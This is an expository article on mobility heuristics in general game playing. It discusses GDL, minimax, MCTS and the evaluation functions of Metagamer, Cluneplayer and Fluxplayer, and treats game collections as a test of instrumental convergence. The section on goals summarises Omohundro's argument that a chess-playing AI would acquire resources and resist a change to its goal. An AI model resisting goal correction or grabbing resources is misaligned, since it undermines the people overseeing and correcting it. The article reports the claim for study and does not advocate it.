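# Mobility heuristics in general game playing: how often does keeping more moves available help?

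## What is general game playing, and why use it to test a claim about goals?

General game playing (GGP) is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games they have not encountered before. Such a program receives the rules when a match starts and must then play without human help. Ordinary game programs are built for a particular game. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained a great deal of chess knowledge from its engineers but could not play checkers.

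Programmers who write general players cannot know which game will come up, so many have relied on rules of thumb that apply to almost any game. One recurring rule is to prefer positions that leave the player more legal moves, a number known as the player's mobility. Some philosophers and AI researchers similarly claim that an agent usually has reason to keep its options open, whatever its goal. Programs that play hundreds of games, with many different ways of winning, seem to offer an easy way to test that claim.

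### What the program receives and what it returns

*The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes how a competition match runs. A central program, the game manager, sends each player a start message containing the match's name, the player's role (white or black, say), the complete rules and two time limits. The start clock limits the time for studying the rules before play begins, and the play clock limits the time for each move. For tic-tac-toe these might be 90 and 30 seconds. Thielscher's *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education* puts the usual time for learning a new game at about ten minutes.

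After that, on each turn, the manager reports the moves everyone has just made and the player sends back one legal move. If the play clock runs out first, the manager picks a legal move for the player. In the first competition, players were not told the name of the game or who their opponents were, so a program with stored chess openings could have used them only after recognising the rules as those of chess.

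The rules are written in the Game Description Language (GDL), a logic language that represents a position as a list of facts. In tic-tac-toe, the facts are the contents of the nine cells and whose turn it is. A few reserved words are used to define the rest of the game, including which moves are legal, when the game ends and what each player scores.

| GDL word | What it fixes | In tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
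| role | the players | white, who marks x, and black, who marks o |
| init | the opening position | nine blank cells, white to move |
| legal | the moves open to a player | mark any blank cell on your turn, otherwise do nothing |
| next | the position after a move | the chosen cell holds the mark and the turn passes |
| terminal | when the game ends | a line of three, or no blank cell |
| goal | each player's payoff, from 0 to 100 | 100 for your own line, 0 for the opponent's, 50 for neither |

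The rule for legal moves looks roughly like this:

`legal(P, mark(R, C)) <= true(cell(R, C, blank)) & true(control(P))`

In words, player P may mark the cell in row R and column C if that cell is blank and it is P's turn. In GDL, all players move at every step, so the player who is waiting has a single dummy move, "noop". Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines of GDL, while chess, according to Genesereth and Björnsson, may take several hundred.

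The payoffs are separate from the rest of the game description, and no rule about legal moves refers to winning. Swapping the 100 and the 0 in the goal rules therefore produces a misère version of the game, which has the same legal moves but reverses the winning condition, so that completing a line loses.

### Why the author's own strategy is no use

Pell (1992), in *METAGAME*, illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment he named the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher will soon receive the rules of an unknown game. He will have a fixed time to write a program for it, and his pay depends on how often the program wins or draws against strong opponents. His colleagues could tell him, "If it is chess, take the best chess program," which is excellent advice for chess but worthless for any game they haven't listed. "Search many moves ahead" applies to more games, but a search needs some way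 to judge the positions it reaches, and in practice people supply that from their knowledge of the particular game.

Pell complained that when a chess program wins, people have usually done most of the analysis beforehand, so the win is better evidence about the programmer than about the program. If the programmer hasn't seen the game, they can't analyze it in advance. They can still build in advice, but only advice general enough to apply to other games. Pell thought researchers were beginning to find features that general, and the one he named was mobility.

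### How a program chooses a move

The legal moves from any position lead to new positions, which lead to others until the game ends. This branching structure is called the game tree. Tic-tac-toe has nine first moves and eight replies to each, which makes 72 two-move openings. A computer can examine all of the game's distinct positions because there are only about 5,000, but chess has more than 10^40, which is too many for any computer to examine.

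Minimax search works backwards through the tree, assuming that the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the program. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between endings worth 100 and 0 to the program, and move B leads to an ending worth 50 whatever the opponent does. The opponent would answer A by choosing the 0, so A is worth 0 despite the possible 100, and the program plays B.

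In a large game the search has to stop before the end, perhaps four or six moves ahead, so it has no payoffs to work back from. It instead uses a heuristic evaluation function, a formula that scores an unfinished position. The score should rise, at least roughly, with the real chance of winning. For tic-tac-toe, one could count the lines a player can still complete and subtract the opponent's. Suppose white has taken the centre. If black replies in a corner, white has five lines left and black has four, a score of 1 for white. If black replies on the middle of an edge, white has six and black has four, a score of 2. The crude formula therefore favours the corner for black, which is correct because, with best play, black draws after taking the corner but loses after taking the edge.

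That formula depends on knowing that lines matter. A general player has to derive its evaluation function from the rules of the game it has just received, or use one that needs no game-specific knowledge. Mobility is attractive because it needs none. Any program that can play legally can already list its legal moves, so it only has to count them.

A second family of methods does not use an evaluation function. In *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games*, Abramson (1987) proposed that the value of a position is the average result of random play from it. A simulated game, whether random or lightly guided, is called a playout. If a program runs 100 playouts after each of two moves and wins 61 from the first and 48 from the second, there is some reason to choose the first, although the results don't show why the position is good.

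Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses more selectively where to run its playouts. *Recent Advances in General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes four steps that the program repeats until its time runs out. The program first follows promising moves through the part of the tree it has already built. It then adds one new position at the end of that path, runs a playout from there to the end of the game, and uses the result to update the average for every position along the path.

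The delicate part is the walk down, since the program should mostly follow moves that have done well but must not neglect moves it has hardly tried. The standard form of MCTS, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q is the move's average result so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the move there, and C is a constant that sets the weight given to exploration. If C is 1 and a win counts as 1, a move with an average of 0.6 over ten tries scores about 1.11, while a move with an average of 0.5 over four tries scores about 1.31. The next playout uses the second move because its fewer tries give it a larger exploration bonus, which outweighs its slightly lower average.

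Świechowski and colleagues attribute the success of MCTS in general game playing mainly to the fact that the program only has to simulate the game and read off the result. MCTS tends to overrate moves that look strong only because most replies are bad. A random opponent usually misses the one good reply, and the program may need a great many playouts before its averages reflect it. MCTS also does better in games such as Connect 4, where every move fills a space and brings the end nearer, than in games like chess, where play can continue without getting closer to an end.

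### From Pitrat's program to Ludii

General game playing predates its competitions. Cazenave (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, l'Intelligence Artificielle et les Jeux*, credits the French researcher Jacques Pitrat with the first general game-playing program, presented in 1968. The program took the rules of a game as two algorithms, one to list the legal moves and one to recognise a win. It could handle only two-dimensional boards, and Pitrat tried it on chess and tic-tac-toe, among other games. He conceded that its heuristics were very weak in some games. The program already used a mobility rule. When David Levy asked after the talk how it behaved in quiet positions, with no tactics to calculate, Pitrat answered that it maximised the number of its own possible moves and minimised the opponent's.

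Pell took up the idea in the early 1990s. To address the Gamer's Dilemma, he proposed a tournament on unseen games, which a public program would generate from a known class. Researchers would know what kind of game to expect but could not prepare for any particular one. *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) describes Metagamer, an entrant for a class of chess-like games that included chess, checkers and shogi. Metagamer analysed the rules of each game to build an evaluation function, including a value for every type of piece. On familiar games, these values were qualitatively similar to the ones experts use.

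Broad interest came with the annual competition that Stanford's logic group started in 2005 at the conference of the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, with a prize of $10,000. About ten to fifteen programs entered each year. The organisers liked to alter familiar games, for example by putting checkers on a cylindrical board or having programs play tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. The first winners, Cluneplayer in 2005 and Fluxplayer in 2006, built evaluation functions for each game. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 with MCTS, and again in 2008 and 2012. Cazenave reports that some variant of Monte Carlo search has won every competition since 2007. A mobility heuristic therefore now has to improve on a search that already uses thousands of playouts, which is harder than improving on a shallow search.

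But GDL descriptions are long and slow to process, and the main public collection grew by only a few games a year. Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019) introduced Ludii, a system that describes games using ready-made concepts such as "board", "piece" and "line". Tic-tac-toe takes 24 symbols in Ludii and 381 in GDL. The team at Maastricht University built Ludii for a historical project that aimed to model the 1,000 most influential traditional games, and by 2022, according to Cazenave, it held more than a thousand games. This gives researchers a large collection of real games that one program can play, which Pitrat and Pell never had.

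### The claim about goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to found a school both have reason to save money.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to machines under the name "basic AI drives". His post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016) summarizes the idea with a system whose goal is to play good chess. If more resources would help it play better, it should try to get them, even if nobody gave it a separate goal of acquiring resources. If a change of goal would mean less chess, it should resist the change.

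The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual name and form in 2012. A 2014 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes his definition, which calls a means convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chance of success across many final goals and many situations. J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, points out that Bostrom advises humility about what a superintelligent machine would want but not about the means it would use. If Bostrom is right, people can predict a good deal about such a machine without knowing anything about its goal.

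Keeping options open is a natural candidate for a convergent means, because an agent that has closed off a path cannot take it later, even if it turns out to lead to the goal. A later theorem about power formalizes one version of this idea.

A collection of games seems suited to testing the claim. Each game supplies a situation, in its board and legal moves, and a final goal, in its payoffs. The goals vary, and include making a line, capturing a king, connecting two sides of a board, and getting rid of one's pieces first. The games' inventors also had no stake in an argument about AI. One test is to match a program that always picks the move after which it will have the most legal moves against a program that picks its moves at random. Neither program uses the goal to choose its moves. If keeping options open serves most goals, the first program should still beat the second in most games.

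Bostrom's claim includes the word "most", which allows for exceptions, so the test needs many games. One game in which extra moves do harm would not refute the claim, and chess alone could not confirm it. Some games cannot test it. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the number of blank cells depends only on how many moves the players have made, so a program that counts available moves rates every move equally and plays no better than one that moves at random.

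Misère versions allow a finer comparison because they change a game's goal but keep its moves. Ludii includes one for Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, as a setting in the same game file. A program that only counts moves will choose the same way in both versions. If it wins more than its share of games in one version and loses more than its share in the other, the benefit of mobility depends on the goal.

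## How do programs measure mobility, inverse mobility and focus?

Programs measure mobility in several ways. The simplest is to count the legal moves a player has in the current position. *Heuristic Search*, a lesson in Stanford's course on general game playing, defines mobility more loosely as a measure of how many things a player can do, which allows for looking further ahead. A program can count the actions available n steps from now, or the positions it could reach within n steps. These counts differ because several orders of play can lead to the same position. In tic-tac-toe, for example, marking the centre now and a corner next turn may produce the same board as marking the corner first.

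### Mobility as a percentage

The course's sample code turns the count into a percentage:

mobility = 100 × (legal moves in this position) / (all actions the player could ever take)

The second number comes from the rules, where the GDL word "input" lists every action a role could take at any point in the game. For tic-tac-toe, the course's lesson *Game Description* derives twenty such entries, ten for each player: one for marking each of the nine cells and one for the empty move, noop.

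The divisor is fixed for a given player in a given game, so the percentage ranks positions in the same order as the raw count. The percentage also runs from 0 to 100, the same scale as GDL payoffs. The course's search program needs a scale like this because it compares its estimates for unfinished positions at the depth limit with the true payoffs of any finished games it reaches.

Mobility percentages and game scores aren't comparable, even though both run from 0 to 100. In chess there are 1,792 ways for some piece to go from one square to another, so a player with 30 legal moves has a mobility of about 2, while a draw is worth 50. A program that scored chess positions by this percentage alone would prefer a draw to any unfinished position, however promising.

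### Focus is the same measure upside down

The course defines focus as the narrowness of the search space and computes it by subtraction:

focus = 100 − mobility

In a game with 60 possible actions, a position with 12 legal moves has a mobility of 20 and a focus of 80, while a position with 3 legal moves has a mobility of 5 and a focus of 95. *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2021) obtains inverse mobility by giving the number of legal moves a negative weight. Focus and inverse mobility both fall steadily as the number of legal moves rises, so they rank unfinished positions identically, and the position with 3 legal moves scores higher on both.

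Focus and a negative weight on the move count can rank positions differently only where the search compares an unfinished position with a finished game. The chess position with 30 legal moves has a focus of 98, which is better than a draw. With a weight of −1 on the move count, it scores −30, which is worse than a loss at 0. This difference comes from the choice of scale, and a programmer can remove it by rescaling.

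Few programs rely on one measure. The course suggests adding several heuristics, each multiplied by a weight, and estimating the weights from practice games during the start clock. An example in the *Ludii Language Reference* (Browne, Soemers and colleagues, 2023) gives material its default weight of 1 and mobility a weight of 0.01, so one piece counts as much as a hundred legal moves. Including both mobility and focus in such a sum adds nothing, because focus is 100 − mobility. If their weights are 3 and 1, the sum is 3 × mobility + (100 − mobility), or 2 × mobility + 100, which ranks positions the same way as mobility alone.

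### Two reasons to want fewer moves

The course gives one reason for focus, which is that it reduces the search. With ten legal moves at every turn, a tree six moves deep has a million end positions. With four, a tree ten moves deep has about as many. A player who steers towards positions with few legal moves can therefore search further ahead.

But the opponent's moves also widen the search tree. If one side has ten moves and the other has four, each pair of turns multiplies the tree by 40, whichever side has the ten. Restricting the opponent therefore narrows the search as much as restricting oneself, and the player keeps all their own choices. The course doesn't include this arithmetic, but it does advise that it is often better to "restrict opponents' moves while keeping one's own options open".

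Opponent restriction on its own is just focus computed for the other player, 100 minus the opponent's mobility. Add the player's own mobility, and what remains, apart from the constant 100, is the player's mobility minus the opponent's. That is relative mobility in percentage form. Most programs use the bare difference in legal moves. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), a study of how humans and language-model agents learn games, the evaluation function for a disc-flipping game includes the term

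5 × (the human's legal moves − the program's legal moves)

so eight moves against five are worth 15 points to the human. A lead in discs is worth 3 points per disc, and only when fewer than ten cells are still empty. Before then the function ignores the disc count.

The other reason for wanting fewer moves is that some games reward it, independent of any effect on search. One ready-made ending that Browne and colleagues document for Ludii gives the win to a player who has no pieces left, and a player close to winning such a game will usually have few moves. Another gives the win to a player whose opponent cannot move, which makes restricting the opponent very nearly the goal itself.

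An experimenter can separate the two reasons by making every program search to the same depth, so that a narrower tree doesn't let a program look further ahead. Stephenson and colleagues fixed the depth at two moves when they compared heuristics in 695 Ludii games. Inverse mobility had the highest win rate, with no ties, in 13 of them. Deeper search cannot explain these results, though luck may explain some of them.

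A player with unlimited computing time would gain nothing from a narrower search, but it would still want to get rid of its pieces in a game that rewards losing them. If focus helps a slow program, that reflects the program's limited computing time and leaves open whether having more moves available helps a player achieve the game's goal.

### Tic-tac-toe, where the count is blind

White moves first, so when three marks are on the board, it is black's turn. Black can mark any of the six blank cells, so six of its ten possible actions are legal, which gives a mobility of 60 and a focus of 40. These scores are the same for all 252 arrangements of two white marks and one black one, whether or not white is about to complete a line.

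The table shows how to calculate each measure for black in any of those positions. L is the number of legal moves black has, M is the number white has, and A is the number of actions black could ever take. D is the number of different places black's legal moves lead to, and P is the number of playable places on the board.

| Measure | Formula | Black, to move, after three marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | L | 6 |
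| Mobility percentage | 100 × L / A | 60 |
| Focus | 100 − 100 × L / A | 40 |
| Inverse mobility | −L | −6 |
| Relative mobility | L − M | 5 |
| Opponent restriction | −M | −1 |
| Influence, as Ludii scales it | D / P | 6/9, or about 0.67 |

Looking further ahead does separate the positions, but not in a helpful way. If white's two marks threaten nothing, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences for the next three moves. If they threaten a line, there are only 100, because in five cases white completes the line on the second move and the game ends. A white program that preferred positions with more continuations would therefore avoid making threats, which is bad strategy in tic-tac-toe.

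In Reversi, by contrast, players constantly change the number of legal moves. A player must place each disc so that it traps a row of enemy discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change sides, so each move makes some cells legal to play and others illegal.

Moves can differ in how much they restrict the opponent as early as the second move of the game. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the middle of the board. Black has four opening moves, all equivalent by symmetry, and white then has three replies. One reply leaves black with four legal moves, and the other two leave black with five. A white program using opponent restriction would choose the reply that leaves four, which may or may not be good play.

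### The waiting player

If the Reversi rules are written in GDL, a white program that measures its own mobility immediately after each of those three replies will get the same count each time. GDL requires every player to have at least one legal move until the game ends, and white, having just moved, has only noop, a move that does nothing.

To pick the move that will leave it the most choice, a program has to look past the opponent's reply to its own next turn. Even the simplest mobility player therefore has to guess how the opponent will reply. It might assume the reply that leaves it the fewest moves, or average over all replies, and these two assumptions can favour different moves.

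The problem is worse for relative mobility. At the start of tic-tac-toe, white has nine legal moves and black has one, a difference of +8 for white. After white's first mark, the difference is 1 − 8 = −7. It is +6 after black's reply and −5 after white's second mark. The sign depends only on whose turn it is, so the negative values don't mean that white's position has worsened.

A search that always stops at the same depth avoids the swing when the players strictly alternate, because every position it scores has the same player to move. The swing returns if the search goes deeper along some lines than others. *Heuristic Search* recommends varying the depth this way, and suggests a large change in mobility as one sign that a line should be searched deeper. In a turn-taking GDL game, such changes would occur constantly. For example, white's mobility in tic-tac-toe drops from 90 to 10 with its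 first move and rises to 70 after black's.

Another remedy is to count the moves the waiting player would have if it were that player's turn. This is easy in a program written for Reversi. A general player would have to find the fact that records whose turn it is and change it. It can't look for the word "control", because game managers commonly replace game-specific words with nonsense, so it would have to work out the right fact from the rules. Ludii's influence measure gives 0 to any player who is not on the move, but Browne and colleagues describe a more advanced version that also tries to estimate the waiting players' influence.

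It is also possible to average each player's count over that player's own turns. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) does so with a measure it names cumulative mobility, which scores finished games for a program that learns by playing. Let M₁ be the average number of moves the first player had on its turns, and M₂ the same for the second player. The finished game is worth

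- M₁ / M₂ if the first player won,
- −M₂ / M₁ if the second player won,
- 0 if they drew.

Suppose the first player averaged 12 moves and the second 8. A win for the first player then scores 1.5, and a loss scores about −0.67. If the averages were reversed, a win would score only about 0.67 and a loss −1.5. Mobility changes the size of the reward but never its sign, so the program can't learn to prefer a loss with many available moves to a win with few. An evaluation function for unfinished positions lacks this safeguard because no one has won yet. Cluneplayer, the 2005 competition winner, used a normalised comparison of the two players' moves to evaluate such positions.

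### Two pieces, one square

Counting legal moves also counts some squares twice. If two white rooks stand at opposite ends of the bottom row of an otherwise empty chessboard, each can move to seven squares up its own column and to the six squares between them, so White's mobility is 26 legal moves. That total counts the six shared squares twice. White's influence is the number of different squares the rooks can reach, which is 20, or 20/64 on Ludii's scale.

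If the right-hand rook moves up one square, mobility rises only slightly, from 26 to 28, while influence, the number of squares within reach, rises from 20 to 26. Influence is the better guide here for a player who wants to cover the board. But when two rooks can reach the same square, influence counts that square once, even though the player has two different moves. The choice of which rook stays behind can matter a great deal in an actual game.

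In some games, the number of moves equals the number of destinations. This is true in Reversi, except when a player must pass, because each available move places a disc on a different cell. Ludii's page for Reversi lists both counts as heuristics, giving mobility "very low importance" and influence "very high importance". Influence is the number of destinations divided by 64, so it needs a much larger weight than mobility to have the same effect on the score. The labels therefore don't mean that destinations matter more than moves in Reversi.

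## How did early general game players decide when mobility matters?

Pitrat's 1968 program applied the same mobility rule to every game. Later programs derived a separate evaluation function from each game's rules, and their designers chose quite different ways to decide how much mobility should count in each one.

### Metagamer: mobility as the price of a piece

Pell's *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes the generator that produced new games for Metagamer by randomly choosing the board size, the complexity of the pieces and their types of movement. According to Schiffel's *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing* (2011), the goal of such a game could be to leave the opponent without a legal move, capture all pieces of a certain type or reach a certain place, and a game could offer several of these ways to win.

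Metagamer's evaluation function used mobility in two ways. The program counted the moves available in the current position, with separate counts for particular kinds of piece and for captures. Before the game began, it also used mobility to set the value of each piece.

The Usenet discussion *deriving piece values from mobility* (Pell, 1993) includes a printout that shows the second use with every other consideration switched off. The value of a chess piece is then the sum of four numbers. Two measure static mobility, the number of moves the piece has on an empty board, one from its best square and one averaged over all squares. The other two do the same for eventual mobility, which counts every square the piece could ever reach but gives less weight to those that take more moves to reach.

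Eventual mobility addresses an objection that the mathematician Noam Elkies raised in the same discussion. On an empty board, a rook has 14 moves from any square and a bishop in the centre has 13, so a plain count rates them nearly equal even though the bishop can never leave squares of one colour. The figures in the printout fit a weighting that halves a square's value for each move needed to reach it. The rook gets 1 for the square it stands on, 14/2 for the squares one move away and 49/4 for the rest of the board, a total of 20.25. The bishop in the centre gets 1 + 13/2 + 18/4, a total of 12.

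The four numbers add up to 95.7 for the queen, 68.5 for the rook, 44.7 for the bishop, 39.9 for the knight and 5.6 for the pawn. Chess players traditionally use 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1. Metagamer puts the pieces in the right order. Relative to the rook, its values for the bishop and knight are about right, but its values for the queen and especially the pawn are too low. Much of a pawn's value comes from the chance to promote it, which these four numbers leave out, though Metagamer's full evaluation also considered what a piece could promote into.

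Pell reports that Metagamer played competitively the first time it played each game, and that its built-in knowledge was useful in games he had not known in advance. When it played chess and checkers against people and specialised programs, it also arrived at some strategies familiar to players of those games. In a later exchange, Pell stressed that the fixed piece values were only one component of the evaluation, and said that his thesis included experiments in which he added dynamic considerations to an otherwise static program. These results support the program as a whole but are weaker evidence about mobility, because a program that sets its piece values by mobility uses mobility even when it appears only to count material.

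Metagamer also had an advantage over later programs because it received its games in a language with explicit terms for pieces, squares, captures and promotions. Levinson (1995), in *General Game-Playing and Reinforcement Learning*, observed that Pell's heuristics applied only to chess-like games, but thought it possible to generalise them.

### How Clune's program found its features

GDL has no built-in notion of a board or a piece, so a program must discover that a game has kings before it can count them. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) describes how Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, did this. The program reduced each game to a much simpler one based on the likely payoff, the chance that the game is about to end, and control, which is Clune's name for relative mobility. It then calculated the exact value of the simplified game and used it to score positions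 in the real one.

Clune's running example is cylinder checkers, in which the left and right edges of the board join. A player wins ordinary checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, but in this version the payoff depends on the difference in pieces, and the game ends after fifty moves or when either player cannot move.

The program first scans the rules for expressions, on the theory that a short description of a game mentions what matters in it. It then turns each expression into a number it can calculate for any position. An expression for "a cell containing a black king" becomes the number of black kings. An expression for "a red piece on row 8" can become a distance, which is 6 for a red piece on row 2 and 3 for one on row 5. A winning line of four can become a fraction, such as 0.75 when three of the four cells are filled. If red and black pieces play matching parts in the rules,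 the program also calculates the difference between their numbers.

This produces far too many features, and Clune's test for choosing among them is stability. The program plays random moves to collect sample positions and calculates

stability = (variance of the feature over all samples) / (average squared change from one position to the next)

Stability is high for a feature that drifts slowly over a game and low for one that jumps about. A raw move count has low stability in tic-tac-toe. In a game that fills the board, white's relative mobility runs +8, −7, +6, −5, +4, −3, +2, −1, 0 over the nine turns. The variance is about 22.5 and the average squared change is 85, so the stability is about 0.26. The number of blank cells falls steadily from 9 to 1 and has a stability of about 6.7.

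Clune therefore had a reason not to use the number of legal moves directly. Schiffel gives the same explanation and adds that a raw count can mislead in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not having to move.

### From features to a score

To estimate control, the program first measures it in the sample positions:

C = (red's moves − black's moves) / (largest total of both players' moves in any sample)

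C lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when red has more moves. The program then takes the stable features that affect which moves are legal and uses least-squares regression to find the weights with which they best predict C. The samples include positions with red to move and positions with black to move, which averages out much of the swing between turns. The regression therefore estimates how many moves a player tends to have with a given set of pieces.

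To weight features by payoff, the program instead constructs two artificial positions that differ in one feature and applies the game's goal rules to both, as if the game were over. For example, if red's payoff is higher in the position with more red pieces, red pieces receive a positive weight, and if it is lower, they receive a negative one. The weights also depend on how stable the features are.

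A second regression estimates T, the probability that the game has ended, from sample positions marked 1 if they are final and 0 if they aren't. Clune then treats the rest of the game as a lottery. With probability T the game ends and red receives the estimated payoff P. Otherwise there is another draw, in which red receives either P or an amount that depends on control. This gives

v = T × P + (1 − T) × ((50 + 50C) × S_C + S_P × P)

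The term 50 + 50C puts control on the same scale as the payoffs, from 0 to 100. S_C and S_P are the stabilities of control and payoff, scaled to add up to 1, so a control estimate gets more weight if it changes smoothly during play.

After ten minutes with the rules of cylinder checkers, the program produced these functions for red:

- P = 50 + 10 × (red's total pieces − black's total pieces)
- C = 0.087 × (red kings − black kings) + 0.042 × (red ordinary pieces − black ordinary pieces)
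- T = 0.083 − 0.002 × (steps left before step 50)
- S_P = 0.341 and S_C = 0.659

Suppose red is two ordinary pieces ahead, the kings are level and 40 steps remain. Then P = 70, C = 0.084 and T = 0.003, and the score is

v = 0.003 × 70 + 0.997 × (54.2 × 0.659 + 0.341 × 70) ≈ 59.6

Control has almost two thirds of the weight here, but it supplies only about 2.8 of the 9.6 points by which red's score exceeds an even 50. This is because the two extra pieces raise P by 20 points and 50 + 50C by only 4.2.

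Mobility mainly affects how the program scores kings. The payoff rules count a king and an ordinary piece alike, so P is 70 whichever kind red has more of. If the two extra pieces are kings, C rises to 0.174 and the score rises three points to about 62.6. This increase, which comes entirely from mobility, is the only advantage the program gives a king over an ordinary piece.

Clune intended the balance to change as a game went on, since it may make sense to seek control in the opening but the payoff is what counts near the end. In cylinder checkers the formula barely does this. T never exceeds 0.083, and at the final step red's lead of two ordinary pieces scores about 60.5 instead of 59.6. (At the first step T is slightly negative, which no probability can be.)

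### How much weight control received

Clune ran the same analysis on four other games. In each, he played two programs against each other that differed only in how they evaluated positions. One used the evaluation produced by the analysis, and the other used a simple alternative called early payoff, which scores an unfinished position by applying the goal rules as though the game had just ended. The programs swapped roles between matches.

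| Game | Weight on control | What the control estimate used | Clune's evaluation | Early payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder checkers | 0.659 | pieces and kings | 59 | 41 |
| Racetrack corridor | 0.271 | walls, pieces in the top row | 100 | 10 |
| Chess | all | pieces, empty squares on the back rows | 100 | 0 |
| Othello | none | no stable feature predicted it | 75 | 25 |
| Chinese checkers, six players | none | no stable feature predicted it | 42 | 30 |

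The last two columns are mean payoffs. In Chinese checkers, three players used each evaluation.

In Othello, a modern form of Reversi, the program gave control zero weight because it could not predict control from any stable feature, so the zero is not evidence about whether having more moves helps a player win. The program's Othello evaluation counted only discs in the corners and along the edges. That is at least better than counting all discs, which Clune notes is a poor strategy through most of the game. But the weights were rough. One corner received 3.361 and the opposite corner 0.789 on a symmetrical board, probably because of the random samples.

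In six-player Chinese checkers, the evaluation was also based on payoff. It rewarded players mainly for reducing the distance their marbles still had to travel, and to a lesser extent for getting them into the goal area.

Racetrack corridor has the opposite problem, a control estimate that looks odd. Each player runs a piece down a lane and can place up to four walls in the other player's lane. The function gives white a higher control score when white's own lane has more walls, probably because black placed those walls and so has fewer left to place, which reduces black's legal moves. The estimate may measure the number of moves accurately and still raise white's score for being obstructed. This does little harm, because a wall adds only about 1.2 points to the score and a step towards the finish adds about 7.3.

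### The chess values

In chess, the program found no stable feature connected with the payoff, which depends on checkmate. After two hours of analysis, its evaluation function consisted only of the control estimate. Its piece weights are in the traditional order, as Metagamer's were. The table rescales both sets of weights so that a rook is worth 5.

| Piece | Traditional value | Metagamer, mobility terms only | Clune's control weights |
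|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Knight | 3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Pawn | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Pell's program and Clune's both got this order from the rules alone, Pell's by calculating moves on an empty board and Clune's by fitting weights to random games. Their agreement is good evidence that mobility explains part of a chess piece's value.

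The sizes of Clune's weights make less sense, since they imply that a player should give up a queen for a rook and two pawns. The function also includes a bonus of 0.022 for each empty square on one's own back row, against 0.004 for a pawn, so clearing one square is worth more than five pawns. Clune attributes this bonus to the mobility that the major pieces gain when they come out from behind the pawns. That plausibly explains why the regression found the bonus, but no chess player would give up five pawns to clear one square. The regression measures what produces moves, which is related to what wins games but not the same.

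### What the scores can tell us about mobility

The model-based evaluation won in all five games, but most of these wins don't show whether mobility helps. The evaluation didn't use control in Othello or Chinese checkers. In racetrack corridor, it also measured each player's distance from the finish, which is an obvious advantage over an opponent that can't distinguish a piece near the finish from one at the start.

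Isolating the effect of mobility would require matching the full program against a copy without the control term. Clune doesn't report that test. Chess comes closest to it because control supplied the entire evaluation, but the opponent, early payoff, was weak. The goal rules of chess deal with checkmate and draws, so early payoff has hardly any basis for preferring one unfinished position to another, and Clune himself calls it poor for chess. Almost any sensible table of piece values would have beaten it, including one a programmer had typed in. The winning program also didn't count its legal moves during play. It counted pieces and empty squares, and mobility had only determined their weights.

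In cylinder checkers, the margin was smaller, at 59–41, but the opponent was more capable. Both programs favoured having more pieces, and the control term mainly added the extra value of kings, so much of the margin may be due to mobility. But Clune says only that he ran each game multiple times, so it is hard to know how much of the 18-point difference is luck.

In his 2011 dissertation, which has the same title as the paper, *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, Clune adds that his programs placed first or second in three consecutive competitions. Competition is a tougher test of the whole method than early payoff was, but the results don't show how much mobility contributed compared with the quality of the search or the payoff estimate.

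A deeper limitation is that the program never checks the goal rules to decide whether control is good or bad, as it does for the number of pieces, so more moves always raise the score. In misère chess, where the goal is reversed, the payoff would still have no stable predictor, and the program would arrive at essentially the same evaluation as in ordinary chess.

If the payoffs in cylinder checkers were reversed, the payoff function would change sign but the control function would not. Red's two-piece lead would then score about 45.9, compared with 43.1 if control were neutral. The program would correctly treat the lead as bad, but less bad than it would with neutral control. In Clune's formula, stability determines how much weight mobility gets, but the programmer decides beforehand whether more mobility raises or lowers the score.

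The general use of mobility seemed to Schiffel to work well for Cluneplayer, but he warned that it could mislead in some games. A player would have to detect those games automatically, which he described in 2011 as an open problem.

### Fluxplayer and mobility by the back door

Fluxplayer, the 2006 winner, scores a position by how nearly it satisfies the logical description of a win (Schiffel and Thielscher 2007, *Fluxplayer*). For example, a puzzle might require block a on block b, b on c, and c on the table. If the program counted each true condition as 1 and each false one as 0, then multiplied them, every position short of the full solution would score 0. Fluxplayer uses less extreme values. With 0.8 for true and 0.2 for false, a position that meets one condition scores 0.032 and a position that meets two scores 0.128, so the score rises as the program makes progress. Fluxplayer's actual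 rule for combining conditions is more elaborate, partly because multiplying a long list of true conditions would otherwise give a very small number. Where the goal involves an amount or a place on a board, the score also reflects how far away it is.

The program applies the same method to the rules for ending the game. It avoids positions close to an ending until it has met the goal, and then seeks them. Many games end when a player has no legal move, and in those games avoiding an early end means keeping moves available. Schiffel and Thielscher say that the evaluation then automatically becomes a mobility heuristic.

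Unlike Clune's program, Fluxplayer therefore bases its preference for having moves available on the game's own rules about endings and payoffs. Schiffel illustrates the benefit with a peg puzzle whose goal is to have no pegs left. Each move removes one peg, so all positions at the same depth have the same number of pegs, and the goal doesn't help the player choose between them. The player has to avoid getting stuck before the last peg is gone.

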